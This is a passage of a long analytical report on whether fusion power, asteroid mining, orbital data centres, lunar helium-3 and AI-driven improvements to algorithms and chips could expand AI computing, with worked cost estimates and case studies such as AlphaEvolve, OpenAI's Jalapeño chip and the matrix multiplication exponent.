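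Fission is the closest competitor, because it also offers steady power with low emissions, and hundreds of reactors already supply electricity. *Rivals could beat CFS to market*, from the investment research site Sacra, reports that TerraPower and X-energy, which develop new kinds of reactor, are courting the same technology companies as CFS and offer earlier delivery dates. Fission projects have also run late. The two newest large reactors in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up about seven years behind schedule.

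These alternatives weaken the return link even if fusion succeeds. Suppose a fusion plant opens in 2033 and powers a data centre that would otherwise have run on gas. The plant reduces emissions but gives AI no additional computing. Fusion adds computing only where the other sources have reached a limit, such as a lack of turbines, land or permits. That could happen in the 2030s if demand keeps growing quickly, but AI's need for a lot of electricity does not by itself show that it will.

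### What the purchase agreements show

Technology companies have nevertheless agreed to buy fusion power. In 2023 Microsoft signed the first such contract, for electricity from Helion's Orion plant, which is to produce at least 50 MW. Particle News reports that Google has agreed to buy 200 MW from ARC, about half of its planned output. Together these come to 250 MW, less than 1% of the 30 GW for AI chips.

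The agreements show that large buyers want fusion power, and they may help developers borrow money. But they are weak evidence that the power will arrive on time, because a buyer in a power purchase agreement normally pays for electricity as the plant delivers it and can sign without being confident that the plant will work. According to Helion, its contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. Neuhauser notes it is unclear whether this includes supplying any electricity.

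Investments put more of a company's own money at risk. NVIDIA's venture fund and Google both joined CFS's $863 million round in 2025, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is a prominent backer of Helion. But an investor can accept a high chance of failure for a small chance of a very large profit, while a company planning a data centre for 2030 needs a power supply it can count on.

Even after a first success, building enough plants to matter would take time. If ARC started in 2032 and the number of similar plants then doubled every two years, there would be 75 of them in about 2044. Together they would supply the amount of power needed for the AI chips sold as of 2025, nearly twenty years earlier. That growth would be very fast for power stations, and it assumes that each generation of plants produces enough spare tritium to start the next.

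## AI and asteroid mining

Fusion researchers can test their software on working machines, but no asteroid mine yet exists for testing mining software. Spacecraft have visited fewer than thirty of the million or more small bodies that astronomers have catalogued, according to *We Built the Spacecraft* by Matt Gialich, who runs AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids for platinum. Most of the evidence about AI in this field therefore comes from telescopes and scientific missions, which have found and reached asteroids but hardly dug into them.

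### Finding an asteroid

A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times. The stars stay in place while an asteroid moves, so software subtracts one image from another and keeps whatever has changed. Most of the changes are satellites, cosmic rays or flaws in the image, and machine learning already helps sort them. *DeepStreaks* (Duev and colleagues, 2019) describes neural networks trained to recognise the streaks that fast near-Earth asteroids leave in images from a Californian telescope. The networks caught 96% to 98% of real streaks and cut the time people spent checking from several hours a day to under ten minutes.

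Astronomers also have to work out which dots on different nights are the same object. With 10,000 unidentified dots a night, three nights give a trillion possible combinations. A program called HelioLinc3D avoids testing them all. It assumes a distance from the Sun and a rate at which that distance is changing, calculates where each dot would then be in space, and looks for dots that fit a single orbit. In 2023 it found an asteroid about 180 metres wide that the usual method had missed. The program relies on geometry and does not learn from examples.

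A longer catalogue of asteroids may not add many places to mine. AstroForge counts about 300,000 metal-rich asteroids within reach. In *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?* (2014), the astronomer Martin Elvis estimated that only about ten near-Earth asteroids could be profitably mined for platinum-group metals (platinum, palladium and four similar metals). About 20,000 are at least 100 metres across, which he took as the minimum size for a profitable platinum mine, but only about one in 2,000 of those is likely to be both rich in these metals and easy to reach. Elvis called his estimate conservative and highly uncertain. It rises about tenfold if spacecraft can make somewhat larger changes of speed, which requires better engines or more fuel.

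### What reflected light reveals

Many minerals absorb particular wavelengths of light, so astronomers can infer what an asteroid is made of from its spectrum, the amount of sunlight it reflects at each wavelength. *Neural network for determining an asteroid mineral composition from reflectance spectra* (Korda et al., 2023) describes a network trained on laboratory spectra of common rock-forming minerals. On samples of known composition, most of the network's estimates were within 10 percentage points of the correct value.

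Metal is harder to identify because its spectrum has almost no distinctive features, and a few parts per million of platinum leave no visible trace. A better algorithm can't recover information that the light doesn't contain. Astronomers once thought the large asteroid Psyche was almost solid iron, but later density estimates suggested a mixture of metal and rock. A NASA probe is due to arrive there in 2029.

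In *Interworld Slingshot Resource Surveys*, Sobron Sanchez proposes firing a laser at an asteroid during a flyby, from 30 to 50 kilometres away, and analysing the light that comes back to identify minerals. Rovers have used this technique only from a few metres, and Sobron Sanchez has led field work with systems that reach 120 metres. With the same equipment, the returning signal would be about 60,000 times weaker at 30 kilometres than at 120 metres. NASA is funding a feasibility study.

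### Steering and landing

AI's best record in space is in navigation, if AI includes software that engineers wrote by hand. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft hit the asteroid Dimorphos at about 6 kilometres per second, 11 million kilometres from Earth. Sending a picture to Earth and getting a command back would have taken 74 seconds, long enough for DART to travel about 450 kilometres, and its target was only about 160 metres wide. *Exploration on autopilot* (Stahl, 2025) describes how an onboard program therefore controlled the spacecraft for the whole final phase. OSIRIS-REx, which collected the Bennu sample, compared its camera images with a catalogue of surface features that people had prepared, and would have backed away if it had predicted a landing on dangerous ground.

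China's Tianwen-2 did something similar on 5 December 2026, when it took a sample from the asteroid 2016 HO3, also called Kamoʻoalewa, the smallest body any spacecraft has sampled. Starting 30 metres above the surface, the probe matched the asteroid's rotation by itself, descended and collected material with brushes and gas jets, according to 李 (2026, *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling*). The asteroid is between 9 and 25 million miles from Earth (Cameron, 2026, *Chinese spacecraft beams back first image of Earth's "mini moon"*), so a radio signal takes between 1.6 and 4.5 minutes to get there and back.

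But Tianwen-2 had arrived in July. People on Earth spent the next five months studying the asteroid's rotation, simulating the operation and sending the probe on practice descents to different altitudes. Software that could do this preparation would save much more time than software that handles only the landing. So far the evidence for this comes from a Mars-like site on Earth, where Stahl reports that a rover that planned its own work completed a science campaign 80% faster than a conventional one. Engineers find such software hard to trust because they can't crash-test a spacecraft and have to rely almost entirely on simulations. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, adds that space missions have little energy, limited communication and few chances to collect training data.

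### Digging and refining

Mines on Earth already use driverless trucks, and sensors that pick out ore on a conveyor belt. These machines depend on gravity to keep the rock in place and on human mechanics to clear jams. On an asteroid, even the behaviour of the ground is hard to predict. When the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft touched the asteroid Bennu, its sampling arm sank about half a metre into a surface that barely resisted.

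AstroForge plans to cut material loose with lasers, crush it to a powder, remove most of the iron and nickel, and return the platinum and palladium to Earth. The company allows three months for mining and twelve for the return trip, according to the Australian Mining Review's *The missions making asteroid mining a reality*. AI could adjust the laser and the sorting as the rock changes, but nobody has tried the full process in space. AstroForge's first satellite, Brokkr-1, was supposed to vaporise artificial asteroid material in Earth orbit in 2023 and separate out the metals (Nanosats.eu's *Brokkr-1 Spacecraft*). It opened its solar panels and made contact, but the company's checklist in *An update on Mission 1 and Mission 2* marks the refinery demonstration as not completed.

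### The companies so far

The best-known earlier ventures never reached an asteroid. Planetary Resources, whose backers included Google's Larry Page and Eric Schmidt, launched two small test satellites, ran short of money and sold itself to a blockchain company in 2018. Deep Space Industries turned to making satellite thrusters, and another space company bought it at the start of 2019. Both needed investors willing to wait many years for any income from mining, and smarter spacecraft would not have changed that.

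AstroForge launched its Odin probe in February 2025 to photograph an asteroid about 100 metres wide and find out whether it was metallic. The company soon lost contact with the $3.5 million probe and declared the mission over on 6 March. According to The Space Review's *The new wave of asteroid mining ventures*, AstroForge thought that either the solar panels had not opened properly or the probe was tumbling. *Hope is all but lost for private asteroid probe in deep space* reports that tumbling would explain why early contacts were so brief. Better onboard software might have stopped a tumble, but it probably could not have freed a stuck panel. AstroForge had seen signs of a panel problem in tests and gave the mission only a 30% chance of success, but it launched anyway because it did not want to lose its place on the rocket.

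AstroForge's next probe, DeepSpace-2, weighs 200 kilograms and will cost about $10 million. Aerospace America reports that it will travel for three to nine months to one of about 28 candidate asteroids, photograph it, and perhaps try to land on it or at least crash into it. AstroForge planned to launch the probe in late 2026 on the same rocket as a Moon lander, IM-3. *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) reports that IM-3's flight has slipped into 2027. In June, Gialich still hoped for mining missions before the end of the decade (Payload's *AstroForge Completes its DeepSpace-2 Spacecraft*).

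DeepSpace-2 will also carry AstroForge's AI system, Solo, in "shadow mode", in which Solo makes decisions but the spacecraft does not carry them out. A separate mission, Autonomy-1, is to give Solo real control in Earth orbit. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that the company intends to send Autonomy-1 no commands after it separates from its rocket. The launch is planned for early 2027, so further delays to IM-3 could mean that Solo takes control before its deep-space trial.

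### What a cargo of platinum would be worth

Suppose platinum sells for $50,000 a kilogram, or about $1,560 an ounce. A mission that cost only $10 million, as much as DeepSpace-2, would have to bring back its own weight in platinum, 200 kilograms, to break even. AstroForge expects profit margins of about 85%, compared with about 7% for mines on Earth. To reach 85%, the same mission would have to return more than 1,300 kilograms.

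A real mining mission would cost more, take years and might fail. If C is its cost, i the annual return investors require, T the years until the sale, s the chance of success and P the price per kilogram, the mass needed to break even is

M = C × (1 + i)^T / (s × P)

With a cost of $100 million, a required return of 15%, a three-year wait and a 50% chance of success, the mission needs a cargo, M, of about 6.1 tonnes. If AI raised the chance of success to 90%, M would fall to about 3.4 tonnes, which is still far more than anyone has brought back from an asteroid.

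The spacecraft would have to process much more rock than it brought home. AstroForge's head of mining, Chapman Snowden, told The Australian Mining Review that metallic asteroids contain 0.5% to 1% platinum-group metals. Iron meteorites, the best available samples of such asteroids, typically contain tens of parts per million, and the richest contain somewhat more than a hundred. Producing one tonne of these metals would take 200 tonnes of ore at 0.5%, but 20,000 tonnes at 50 parts per million, even if no metal were lost in processing. Processing 20,000 tonnes in three months would mean handling more than 200 tonnes a day.

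If mining succeeded on a large scale, it would also push down the price. The world uses roughly 250 tonnes of platinum a year. Suppose that a 1% fall in price raises demand by about 0.5%, and that existing mines keep producing as much as before. If a company sells q extra tonnes a year, the price becomes

P = $50,000 / (1 + q/250)²

| Extra platinum sold per year | Value at the old price | New price per kilogram | Actual revenue |
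|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | $50 million | $49,600 | $50 million |
| 25 tonnes | $1.25 billion | $41,300 | $1.0 billion |
| 250 tonnes | $12.5 billion | $12,500 | $3.1 billion |
| 1,000 tonnes | $50 billion | $2,000 | $2.0 billion |

Under these assumptions, revenue cannot exceed $3.1 billion a year. The true limit could be higher, because some mines on Earth would close and people would find new uses for cheaper platinum. The market was also short by about 30 tonnes in 2025, which would make the first cargoes easier to sell. But the table shows why multiplying an asteroid's metal content by today's price gives a meaningless value. AstroForge says a single asteroid could supply the Earth for 200 years, and nobody could sell that much at close to the current price.

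### Is intelligence the obstacle?

AI could make missions cheaper to run. NASA's science directorate spent $2.4 billion on mission operations during the 2010s, and Stahl calculates that a 15% saving would have paid for another DART. AI could also help a small team manage many probes at once, which is AstroForge's main reason for developing Solo. A company with 28 candidate asteroids could learn much faster by visiting ten of them at the same time.

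AI can't do much about the length of each trip. One attempt takes about 30 months if the spacecraft takes eight and a half months to build, as Odin did, and then needs six months to reach the asteroid, three to mine it and twelve to return. Even if AI designed and built the spacecraft instantly, the attempt would still take 21 months, making it only 1.4 times faster. Gialich told Aerospace America that heat and communications will always be the hardest things to get right. For example, DeepSpace-2's radio has a range of up to 20 million kilometres (AstroForge), but Kamoʻoalewa can be twice as far away.

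Weak demand is a separate obstacle for companies that want to mine water, because few spacecraft can use water or the hydrogen and oxygen made from it. Karman+, a start-up that raised $20 million in early 2025, plans to be its own first customer by refuelling space tugs that keep old satellites in position. Its first mission, which it hoped to launch as soon as 2027, would try to dig up kilograms of material but would not return any to Earth. AI could make the tugs easier to operate, but the business would still depend on satellite owners hiring them.

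### Metals for AI hardware

Gialich writes that many asteroids are extraordinarily rich in materials required "to scale AI compute". Supplying these materials is how asteroid mining would help AI in return, but the link looks weak for most of them.

| Material | Use in AI hardware | Main limit on supply | Amount in asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Chips | Purification and chip-making | Plentiful, but also plentiful on Earth |
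| Copper | Wiring and power equipment | Mines and smelters | Low |
| Gallium, germanium | Power electronics, optical links | Refining, export controls | Traces, mainly in metallic asteroids |
| Rare earths | Magnets in fans and disk drives | Processing, mostly in China | Lower than in the Earth's crust |
| Platinum-group metals | Disk drives, connectors | A few mining regions | High compared with the Earth's crust |

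Platinum-group metals are the most plausible candidate, but AI hardware contains very little of them. Even if a $30,000 AI processor contained a whole gram, which is almost certainly far too much, free metal would reduce its cost by less than 0.2% at $50 a gram. A shortage could still matter, because a factory can't finish a product if one ingredient is missing. But manufacturers could probably outbid other buyers for the small amounts they need, and new refineries or recycling plants would be quicker to build than an asteroid mine. AI developers have mostly been short of advanced chips, memory and electric power, which a cargo of platinum would not provide.

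### A space industry that builds itself

The strongest long-run case for asteroid mining is that it could supply industry in space, rather than metal for Earth. In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013), the NASA physicist Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed landing a small set of machines on the Moon that would use local material to make more machines. People would operate them remotely at first, which is possible because a signal takes less than three seconds to reach the Moon and return. The machines would gradually become autonomous and then spread to the asteroid belt, where the delay is much longer.

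"Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization" presents a model in which 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over about 20 years, would grow into 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots. With faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes from Earth, the total could reach 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots. Within another few decades, the industry could have millions of times the industrial capacity of the United States. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, which would take 40 years if the industry doubled every two years, or 200 years if it doubled every ten.

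If the machines can make a share c of their own mass, each tonne from Earth supports 1/(1−c) tonnes of industry. Turning 12 tonnes into 156 requires a share of about 92%, and turning 41 into 40,000 requires 99.9%. The last few per cent include computer chips, which are light enough to import but extremely hard to make, so Metzger and colleagues planned to import electronics in the early stages.

A lack of capable AI could be the main obstacle to asteroid mining. A factory in space without technicians has to diagnose its own faults, repair its robots and cope with unfamiliar rock, and AI that could do this would remove one of the biggest doubts about whether such a factory could work. But the same AI could run mines, power stations and chip factories on Earth, where spare parts are close by. It would probably transform industry on Earth first, and that industry would supply AI developers with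 chips and electricity. Space would become more attractive later if land, energy or environmental damage limited growth on Earth. Nobody has yet built a factory, even on Earth, that makes nearly all of its own parts from raw rock.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to move the computers that run AI into space much sooner. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for groups of satellites that carry its AI chips and exchange data by laser. The satellites would orbit in almost constant sunlight. Google aimed to launch two prototypes by early 2027. Also in November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with an NVIDIA H100, a powerful AI processor. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

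Solar power for a data centre in orbit requires heavy equipment, which is expensive to launch. If a satellite weighs 20 kilograms for every kilowatt it supplies and lasts five years, launching it at $3,000 a kilogram costs $12,000 per kilowatt per year. Electricity for a data centre on Earth costs roughly $570 to $790 per kilowatt per year. Google thinks launch prices could fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s. Launch would then cost about $800 per kilowatt per year, similar to the electricity bill on Earth, but that excludes the cost of the satellite itself.

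Cooling is also difficult, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A flat panel at 27 °C radiates about 800 watts per square metre from its two sides combined, so each megawatt of computing needs roughly 1,200 square metres of panel. Engineers also can't easily replace a broken chip. Orbital data centres may still appeal to companies that can't get a grid connection or a permit on Earth, as expensive fusion power might.

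Asteroids could supply material for the panels and frames. At 20 kilograms per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt data centre would weigh 20,000 tonnes. If 90% of that came from space, rockets would have to lift only 2,000 tonnes. This is the most direct way asteroid mining could add to the world's computing power, but it would need factories in orbit as well as mines.

Cheap launch would also weaken the case for asteroid mining. If a rocket can deliver a kilogram for $200, asteroid material in the same orbit can't be worth much more than $200 a kilogram plus the cost of making the equivalent material on Earth. Karman+'s chief executive, Teun van den Dries, told The Space Review that cheap launch does not exist, because SpaceX keeps raising its prices. If he is right, asteroid material would be worth more, but fewer companies could afford to put data centres in orbit.

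### Helium-3 from the Moon

Helium-3, a rare form of helium that could be mined on the Moon, would help quantum computers rather than AI directly. The refrigerators that cool superconducting qubits use a mixture of helium-3 and ordinary helium. Most helium-3 comes from the decay of tritium, much of it originally made for nuclear weapons. In 2025 the refrigerator maker Bluefors agreed to buy up to 10,000 litres of helium-3 a year, for delivery from 2028 to 2037, from Interlune, an American company that plans to extract it from lunar soil.

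At an assumed price of $2,500 a litre, helium-3 costs about $19,000 a gram, nearly 400 times as much as platinum in the example above, which makes it a much better cargo. But lunar soil contains only around ten parts per billion, so Interlune would have to process more than 130,000 tonnes of soil to collect 10,000 litres, or about 1.3 kilograms, even if it captured every atom. Snowden, whose company chose platinum instead, expects helium-3 to become valuable eventually but can't say whether that will take days or 20 years.

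A shortage of helium-3 could slow the growth of superconducting quantum computers, so lunar supplies might one day speed up that part of the field. The effect would be limited because the refrigerators that cool these computers reuse their helium-3, and suppliers could also recover more from tritium on Earth. Quantum computers that use trapped ions or neutral atoms don't need these refrigerators.

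## AI improving its own algorithms, software and chips

Quantum computers, fusion plants and asteroid mines could help AI only after someone has built a new industry. AI developers have a much shorter route, because language models can work on the programs and chips that run them. If a model makes that software 10% faster, the developer can install the new version and benefit within days. There is little doubt that AI can help improve AI in this way, but it is less clear how large the gains are and how long they can continue.

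### Propose, test and keep the best

Most of the results come from a simple kind of search, which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made widely known in May 2025:

1. People supply a working program and an automatic test that gives each version a score, such as its running time.
2. A language model reads some of the best versions so far, along with their scores, and proposes changes to the code.
3. The system runs each new version, rejects those that give wrong answers and scores the rest.
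4. The best versions go into a database and become the starting material for the next round.

Only a small share of the model's proposals need to work. Suppose one in fifty makes a program 2% faster. After 500 proposals, the system has found about ten improvements, and the program runs 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 times as fast. The time each test takes matters much more. At one minute per test, 500 tests take a little over eight hours. If each test requires training a new language model for a week, they take almost ten years, unless the developer has enough hardware to run many at once. The method therefore suits short pieces of code better than decisions about how to build the next model, although developers can try some of those decisions on small models first.

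Google reported three main gains from using AlphaEvolve in its own operations. The system sped up one kernel (a short program that runs a core calculation on a chip) by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming Google AI chip.

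### Models that speed themselves up

The language models behind AlphaEvolve are now well out of date, and newer ones have produced larger savings. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that calibrated the MIT qubits, rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to serve its models to customers. Together with the model's other work on kernels, this cut the total cost of serving by 20%, so the same budget pays for 1.25 times as much output. This figure is more informative than most because it covers the whole cost of serving rather than a single kernel. However, OpenAI reported it about its own model and does not estimate how much its engineers would have saved in the same time without the model.

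GPT-5.6 Sol also improved a technique called speculative decoding. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and normally needs one pass through the whole network for each token. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Suppose the draft model guesses four tokens, and the large model accepts each with probability a until it rejects one. The large model always adds one token of its own, so the average number of tokens per pass is

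1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴

GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, a smaller model that proposes tokens for the main model to check. It then supervised the training of a new draft model and stepped in when hardware failed. OpenAI reports that token generation became more than 15% more efficient. For example, if a draft model proposes four tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, the main model generates an average of 3.36 tokens per pass. Raising that chance to 87% increases the average to 3.86, or 15% more.

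According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published twenty days earlier, none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the level that calls for special precautions. A model can evidently help cut its own running costs by a fifth and still be rated below that threshold by its developer.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs whenever it releases a model. Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

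### Why 52 times faster can mean a few per cent

The 52-fold figure depends on the starting code. Anthropic's test gives every model the same starting code, which makes it useful for comparing models, but that code has a lot of room for improvement. The code that companies use for their largest training runs has much less, because engineers have already spent years on it.

For example, NVIDIA's cuBLAS, a library of kernels for matrix multiplication, reaches 70% to 80% of the hardware's maximum speed on large matrices, according to *Fast matrix multiplication* (2026). On those figures, a perfect replacement that did the same arithmetic could be at most 1.25 to 1.43 times as fast. The new kernels in *Joule is FLOP* (2026) beat the best available cuBLAS kernel in 59 of 60 tests on NVIDIA's B200 processor, but by an average of only 4.9%. Part of that gain came from keeping data on the half of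 the chip that uses it. An exhaustive search through the options in existing libraries took 13 to 63 minutes and gained only 1.2% over the default settings of the AI software PyTorch.

Amdahl's law limits the gain further, because each kernel is only part of the work. AlphaEvolve made one kernel run 1.23 times as fast, which saves about 19% of that kernel's running time. If that shortened Gemini's training by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even removing it altogether would have saved only about 5%.

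Small percentage savings are valuable at this scale. All AI chips sold as of 2025 would together draw roughly 30 GW, so a 1% saving is 300 MW, three-quarters of the planned output of the ARC fusion plant. A software update can deliver that saving without any construction, but gains of this kind run out as the code approaches the limits of the hardware.

Better training methods and network designs have no such obvious ceiling, because they can reduce how much arithmetic a model needs. Anthropic describes an experiment in which agents worked on a research question of this more open kind, namely how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model performed only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it performed as well as it does when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A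 team of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing.

That is a very large improvement on the human result, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Tests on small models are cheap enough to allow many rounds of search, but the winning method may score well because of something that is true only of small models, and checking this on a large one is slow and expensive.

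### Multiplying matrices

A faster way to multiply matrices, or tables of numbers, might help nearly every AI model, because each layer of a neural network multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. Each entry in the result combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second, which takes n multiplications if both matrices have n rows and n columns. The result has n² entries, so the ordinary method needs n³ multiplications.

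In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so a program can multiply two n×n matrices by repeating the method inside each block. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, and since 2^2.81 ≈ 7, the total is about n^2.81 operations. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the smallest power that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because a program has to write down n² results, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

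OpenAI's models produced an answer within about two months. Decades of human work had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371. OpenAI reported an exponent below 2.258 in late September 2026 and one of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. On 24 November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, which puts ω at exactly 9/4. OpenAI reports that it has formalised this value in the proof checker Lean, for methods that add, subtract and multiply but do not divide. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. Applying a faster method repeatedly would shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows.

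OpenAI's October proof established that methods approaching 9/4 exist without producing one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an explicit method. It starts with a simpler task, multiplying one polynomial A by many others, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Instead of doing this separately for each, Pass multiplies A by c combinations:

P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, …, P_c − zP_(c+1)

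If we multiply the second result by z, the third by z² and so on, and then add up all the results, the middle terms cancel. Only A × P₁ and −z^c × A × P_(c+1) remain, and for large enough c they are far enough apart to read separately. The first product then gives the second, the second gives the third, and so on, so c multiplications yield c + 1 products. Pass also uses the empty stretch between the two remaining terms to hold part of one more product. The drawback is that each combination is slightly longer than the original polynomials.

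Pass repeats the trick in many variables at once and converts the result into a method for matrices. For a given c, it can reach any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The exponent is 2.367 for c = 10, already slightly better than the record before September, and 2.26 for c = 100. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 9/4.

### Can chips use the faster methods?

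An exponent describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices and leaves out constant factors. If a method needs C × n^2.25 operations, it beats the ordinary n³ only when n^0.75 > C, or n > C^(4/3). With a C of one million, n would have to exceed 100 million. A matrix of that size has 10¹⁶ entries and takes 20,000 terabytes at two bytes per entry. The matrices in language models usually have thousands or tens of thousands of rows. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous, and Maier likewise expects no change in practical computing.

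The lower bound gives chip designers a long-term limit on improvements in algorithms. According to OpenAI's paper, an exact method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for any n of at least 2, although the Lean version does not cover this exact figure. With n = 10,000, the ordinary method uses a trillion multiplications and the bound is 500 million, so no future algorithm of this kind can reduce the number more than 2,000-fold. Practical methods are still far from that limit.

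An older AI result, found by AlphaEvolve in 2025, is much closer to practical use. It multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the ordinary method and 49 for Strassen's method applied twice. Other researchers soon extended the result to ordinary numbers. It lowers the exponent only from Strassen's 2.807 to 2.792, and it requires extra additions.

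In *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) reduced these additions and other simple operations from 315 to 204. If a program applies the method all the way down to single numbers, the leading term of its operation count for n × n matrices is 7.375 × n^2.792, compared with 6 × n^2.807 for the standard form of Strassen's method. The new method uses fewer operations only for matrices with more than about a million rows. Rewriting the matrices in a more convenient form beforehand lowers the constants to 5.67 for the new method and 5 for Strassen's, and the break-even point to about 4,500 rows, not counting the work of rewriting them.

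Real software would apply the trick only once or twice, rather than down to single numbers, and leave the rest to dedicated circuits on the chip that multiply small blocks very quickly. *Fast matrix multiplication* calculates that one round of an accurate 48-multiplication method would save 25% of the circuits' time on large matrices (48 is 25% less than 64), and two rounds about 45%. Programmers have gained 20% to 30% on graphics processors by using Strassen's method this way, but chip makers have not adopted it for general matrix multiplication.

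Precision is the main reason. The fast methods add blocks together before multiplying them, and AI chips save time and energy by using numbers with very few bits. A common 4-bit format can represent 1 and 4 but not 5, so 1 + 4 must be rounded to 4 or 6. This rounding affects scientific calculations with longer numbers much less, but AI customers pay for most of the chips.

If engineers solved the precision problem and multiplication took up 70% of a model's running time, cutting multiplication time by 25% would make the whole model 1/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75) ≈ 1.2 times as fast. The gain would be smaller when a model is writing an answer, because the chip then spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. AI has therefore greatly advanced the theory of matrix multiplication but has hardly changed the speed of AI.

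### AlphaChip and the problem of checking a chip

AI can also help design chips. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a program trained by reinforcement learning could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took experts months. The program, now called AlphaChip, places one block at a time and is rewarded for layouts with short wires and little crowding.

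Researchers still dispute whether AlphaChip lays out chips better than older software. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and others rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that a decades-old search technique and a commercial program usually produced better layouts and ran faster. Google's researchers answered in 2024 that the critics had not first trained the program on other chips, which is how it is supposed to learn, and had given it far less computing power than the original work used. They added that Google had used AlphaChip in several generations of its own AI chips, which makes it hard to argue that the method doesn't work at all. But Google keeps its chip designs secret, so outsiders can't compare AlphaChip's layouts with those the best rival software would have produced for the same chips.

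Verification, or checking that a design does what it should before a factory makes it, takes up a large part of most chip projects. Fixing an error in a finished chip may require a new set of masks (the patterns that the factory prints onto silicon) and months of waiting, whereas software can be fixed with a new download. How well AI can help with verification depends on the circuit. A multiplier for two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion possible pairs of inputs, and a computer can try them all, so the propose-and-test method can check every proposed design completely. A whole processor also has memory, so its behaviour depends on everything that happened before, and testing cannot cover every case. An AI agent can write many more tests than an engineer, but any error those tests miss will go unnoticed until the chip comes back from the factory.

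### OpenAI's Jalapeño

The most detailed recent case is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom to run trained language models. OpenAI says in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that AI helped explore possible designs, shortened the rounds of measuring and verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits.

Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI says AI made the chip's matrix engines 10% smaller and its units for simpler arithmetic 8% smaller. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had earlier spoken of "massive area reductions", according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. If the matrix engines took up 30% of the chip and the simpler units 10%, the savings would together free less than 4% of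 its area. "Massive" is a stretch, though the savings are useful because they leave room for more computing on the same piece of silicon.

OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, while Shan and colleagues say about 16 months. Shan and colleagues count from the middle of 2024, when OpenAI started to hire the team. OpenAI counts from the first RTL, the code that specifies the circuits in detail, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from the conference where OpenAI presented the chip. Neither period includes manufacturing, although OpenAI (2026) wrote in its June announcement that the chip had gone "from design to production" in nine months.

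| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and early design work |
| Late 2024 | Overall architecture |
| About February 2025 | Detailed design begins |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| By June 2026 | Samples run AI models in the laboratory |
| End of 2026 | First use in data centres (planned) |
| 2027 | Volume production, mostly late in the year (planned) |

Nine months is still very fast for a custom chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeno inference processor*. OpenAI attributes the speed partly to AI, but also to close work between its software and hardware engineers and to Broadcom's expertise in turning designs into silicon.

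OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt from Jalapeño as from NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems at peak output. For a company short of power, this is worth far more than cheap electricity. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests but consider NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips a fairer comparison. Jalapeño also produced more output per megawatt than Rubin, at about the same cost per token. The tests used single requests rather than the long series of steps that agents work through. Nobody has separated the effect of AI-assisted design from the effects of good human design and newer memory.

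### The wait for the factory

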